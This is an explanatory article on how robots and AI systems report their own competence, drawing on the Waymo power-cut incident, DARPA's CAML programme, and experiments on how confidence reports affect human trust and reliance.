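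Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The fleet had since grown, and this power cut was much larger. The rate of requests was acceptable when a few cars had separate problems, but became unmanageable when many cars had the same problem at once. Testing each car on its own would not have revealed this overload.

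The event that causes the requests for help can also cut off that help. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. Answering requests one at a time may not clear the streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have to move them in a particular order.

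During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began updating the whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

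Giving cars information about a power cut saves them from sending the same question hundreds of times, but it also makes them more likely to make mistakes at the same time. For example, many cars could misjudge junctions if the information is out of date and some lights are working again. Cars still need a safe way to wait when they get no answer, such as pulling over before the junction.

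## What competence reports do for the people who receive them

A request for help or a warning of low confidence is useful only if the person who receives it responds well. DARPA funded CAML on the premise that people would trust a machine to the right degree if it reported its competence. In *Draper Teaches Robots to Build Trust with Humans*, the engineering company Draper quotes CAML-funded researchers who write that people need a basis for "correctly using and relying on robotic autonomy". DARPA's premise can be tested by checking whether people who receive reports rely on the machine more often when it would succeed and less often when it would fail, and whether the person and machine together get better results.

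Higher trust alone would not confirm the premise. In an invented example, a robot would succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and a supervisor decides whether to let it attempt each one.

| Reports | Successful runs allowed | Failed runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 |
| Accurate | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 |
| Always "very good" | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |

A robot that always reports "very good" confidence might get the highest trust ratings in a questionnaire, but it fails 30 more times than one with accurate reports. Researchers therefore need to measure both *reliance* (what people let the robot do) and *reported trust* (how much they say they trust it). In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) similarly call for measuring how such robots interact with people, as well as measuring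 the robots themselves.

### Experiments with self-assessing robots

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, measured trust and performance in 155 people recruited online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid whose map stayed dark until the robot explored it. They could steer by hand, switch to automatic control or abort the task. Entering a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course under automatic control. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made by hand.

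In some tasks, the robot first reported its confidence that it would reach the goal, on a scale of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the label was *informed*, meaning it came from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulated runs. For others, the software picked a label at random. All participants also did tasks without reports. The researchers also varied the driving. Some robots followed their plan, while others chose at random about half the time.

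The table gives effect sizes. Cramér's V runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Failures | Trust in reliability | Trust in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving vs partly random driving | Fewer (V = 0.35) | Higher (d = 1.0) | Higher (d = 1.13) |
| Informed reports vs no reports | Fewer (V = 0.22) | No significant change (p = 0.25) | No significant change (p = 0.06) |

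Informed reports reduced failures without clearly raising reported trust. They also changed reliance, which Conlon and colleagues measured by the *control proportion*:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves)

If the robot makes 15 moves and the person 5, the control proportion is 0.5. This proportion was significantly lower after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones. People therefore drove more when the robot's confidence was low, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

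However, people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. The analysis of failures compared people who saw informed reports only with people who saw none, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accurate information, since any warning might have made people more careful. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been abandoned tasks rather than successes. Aborting left a participant with 2 points and success with up to 5, so aborting was the better choice only when the chance of success was below about 40%. The test also treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

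A second paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), compared computed self-assessments with random ones in an online navigation task. It reports that the computed ones improved performance, led to better-informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust. The setting is close to that of the first study, so the paper adds little evidence about other kinds of work.

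Israelsen and colleagues gave people a simpler decision in an experiment with the doughnut truck, in which 255 online supervisors looked at maps and approved or cancelled deliveries. The supervisors earned money for successful deliveries, paid a small penalty for cancelling and paid a large one if the gang caught a truck they had sent. Those who received both the outcome assessment and the solver-quality report completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, but their reported trust was only slightly higher. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase as a sign that trust matched the truck's real abilities on a difficult task, although it could also mean that the reports hardly affected how people felt about the truck.

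These reports came before the task, and there is much less evidence on reports that change during a run. Israelsen and colleagues list the 2024 work on event-triggered reports among their studies with human participants, but in that paper the first author, who knew what the labels meant and when the obstacle would appear, played the supervisor in all ten demonstration runs. Conlon and colleagues themselves write that full studies with human subjects are still needed.

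### Showing behaviour instead of stating confidence

People can also judge a robot's competence by watching it. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) tested how well short video clips convey what an agent can do. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. Another saw cars from so far away that it became too cautious and often ran out of time. The third never got past level 1 because its training had punished deaths in the river so heavily that it avoided the water.

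The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each participant saw six of 11 kinds of video summary, most of which had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants believed they were watching human players, and rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and needed help. The scores in the table run from 0, where the ratings matched the relative performance of the three agents, to 1, where they differed from it as much as possible.

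| Clips shown | "Can reach advanced levels" | "Needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Difficult situations only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a difficult to a favourable situation | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of common situations showed how far the agents could get but not their need for help, while clips of rare situations did the reverse. A mixture of the two showed both well. But people who saw one clip of every kind were the least confident in their answers, and Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them.

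Viewers could not tell from any kind of summary what was wrong with the agent that avoided water. They thought it needed practice everywhere, although it could cross the road and had trouble only at the river. The researchers suggest adding performance figures and a short description of what each clip shows. The experiment measured only viewers' perceptions, since nobody had to decide whether to let an agent play.

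### Choosing the form of a report

BAE Systems' sample reports for MindfuL are more specific than a label such as "good". For example, one gives 80% accuracy over 100 runs in rain and recommends that a person take over. No published study appears to have tested these reports on operators, so the evidence for each part of them has to come from other systems.

A label is quick to read, but its meaning depends on thresholds that the reader may not know. For example, if only success and failure count, an 80% chance of success gives an outcome assessment of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1, which the grid study's thresholds would label "good". On the scale from 0 to 1 that Conlon and colleagues used in 2024, the same chance would give 0.8, labelled "very good". An operator who should let a car drive on only above a 96% chance of success can't apply that rule to either label. None of the robot experiments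 described above compared labels with numbers.

A report could state the confidence interval for a system's success rate, such as 71 to 87% for 80 successes in 100 runs, because few operators would work it out from the count of past runs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI system, cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when given an estimate and its interval than when given the estimate alone.

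Reports also need to distinguish between conditions. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter argued that an overall reliability figure makes it hard for operators to decide whether to follow a system's advice in a particular case. They tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft and continually updated its confidence. According to slides published by the US National Defense Industrial Association, the display showed confidence over time as a trend line and led to better-calibrated trust than an overall reliability figure did.

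MindfuL's recommendation to take over saves the operator a decision, but a wrong recommendation may do more harm than a wrong description of the problem. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested this with 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which recommends an action. Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays. A robot whose competence estimates are unreliable in new conditions may therefore be safer if it reports the conditions and the evidence instead of recommending an action.

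Lastly, designers must decide when to send a new report, because frequent updates may take up too much of the operator's attention. With event-triggered reports, they control the frequency through the surprise threshold. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive setting for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a food delivery robot, because every reassessment delays the robot.

Frequent alarms are also less informative when failures are rare. If a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, a monitor with the rates of FIPER's sensitive version (91% of failures caught, 35% false alarms) would raise about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be right. An operator might reasonably start to ignore them. There seems to be no experiment on how people respond to many competence reports over weeks of work. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*,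 Okamura and Yamada propose a method that looks for signs of too much or too little trust and tries to correct it. According to the NDIA slides, their guideline is to give cues only when a person's trust needs correcting, and every kind of cue they tested improved trust calibration compared with giving no cue.

### When people ignore or misread confidence

Most recent experiments on stated confidence use AI systems that give advice, not robots. They show that people don't always follow a system's stated confidence and don't always benefit from it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This suggests that a robot might do better to explain why its confidence is low, such as rain on the camera, than to give only a percentage.

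People also weigh the advice against their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of the participant's confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point would lower that chance to about 37%. Relying on confidence this way is sensible if confident people are usually right, but it would make an operator who is confident and wrong hard to warn.

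An AI's high stated confidence can reassure people without helping them decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct affected these ratings less. The kind of explanation changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

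Too little confidence also causes problems. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that underconfident AI led people to reject advice they should have used, so their accuracy improved less. A developer who lowers every estimate to be safe may therefore lose much of the benefit of a capable system.

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for such errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the stated confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores differed between groups.

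| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People in the overconfident group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

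Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people turn the stated confidence c into their own estimate v that the AI is right:

log( v/(1 − v) ) = b + w · log( c/(1 − c) )

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its stated confidence. At the start, b was about 0.60 on average, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. After each trial, b changes by a fraction α of the error:

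new b = b + α(g − v)

The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 0.2, one wrong answer at a stated 50% would lower b from 0.60 to 0.47, and the next stated 50% would seem like 62%. The model updates w in a similar way, so people in the model can learn that high confidence is a bad sign.

The experiment made learning easy. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time, and the bias never changed. A robot's estimates, by contrast, may be accurate in daylight and far too high on wet nights, so its supervisor would have to learn a separate correction for each condition. The experiment's fifty trials also took minutes and each mistake cost a cent, whereas a supervisor can't learn from dozens of crashes.

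### From online tasks to trained operators

Participants in the grid study watched one robot, had little training and risked only a few points. A trained operator may already know the robot's weaknesses and gain little from a report, or may be supervising several machines and have time to read only a label. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the benefit for professionals.

The icing experiment comes closer to such work because its participants were pilots acting under time pressure. Like the people in the grid study, they were vulnerable to wrong information, so training evidently does not remove the problem. But the experiment took place in a simulator with only nine pilots per group, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

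*Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a preliminary study of tools for choosing where to divert a flight, found that pilots demanded a guarantee that a system was trustworthy and refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. They seemed to prefer unobtrusive support that helped them understand the situation before they had to decide. A competence report might therefore suit them better during planning, or while conditions are slowly worsening, than as a last-minute alarm.

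*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 participants explored an area with a real ground robot that gave updated competence reports, while also completing other tasks. The project page does not yet include any results.
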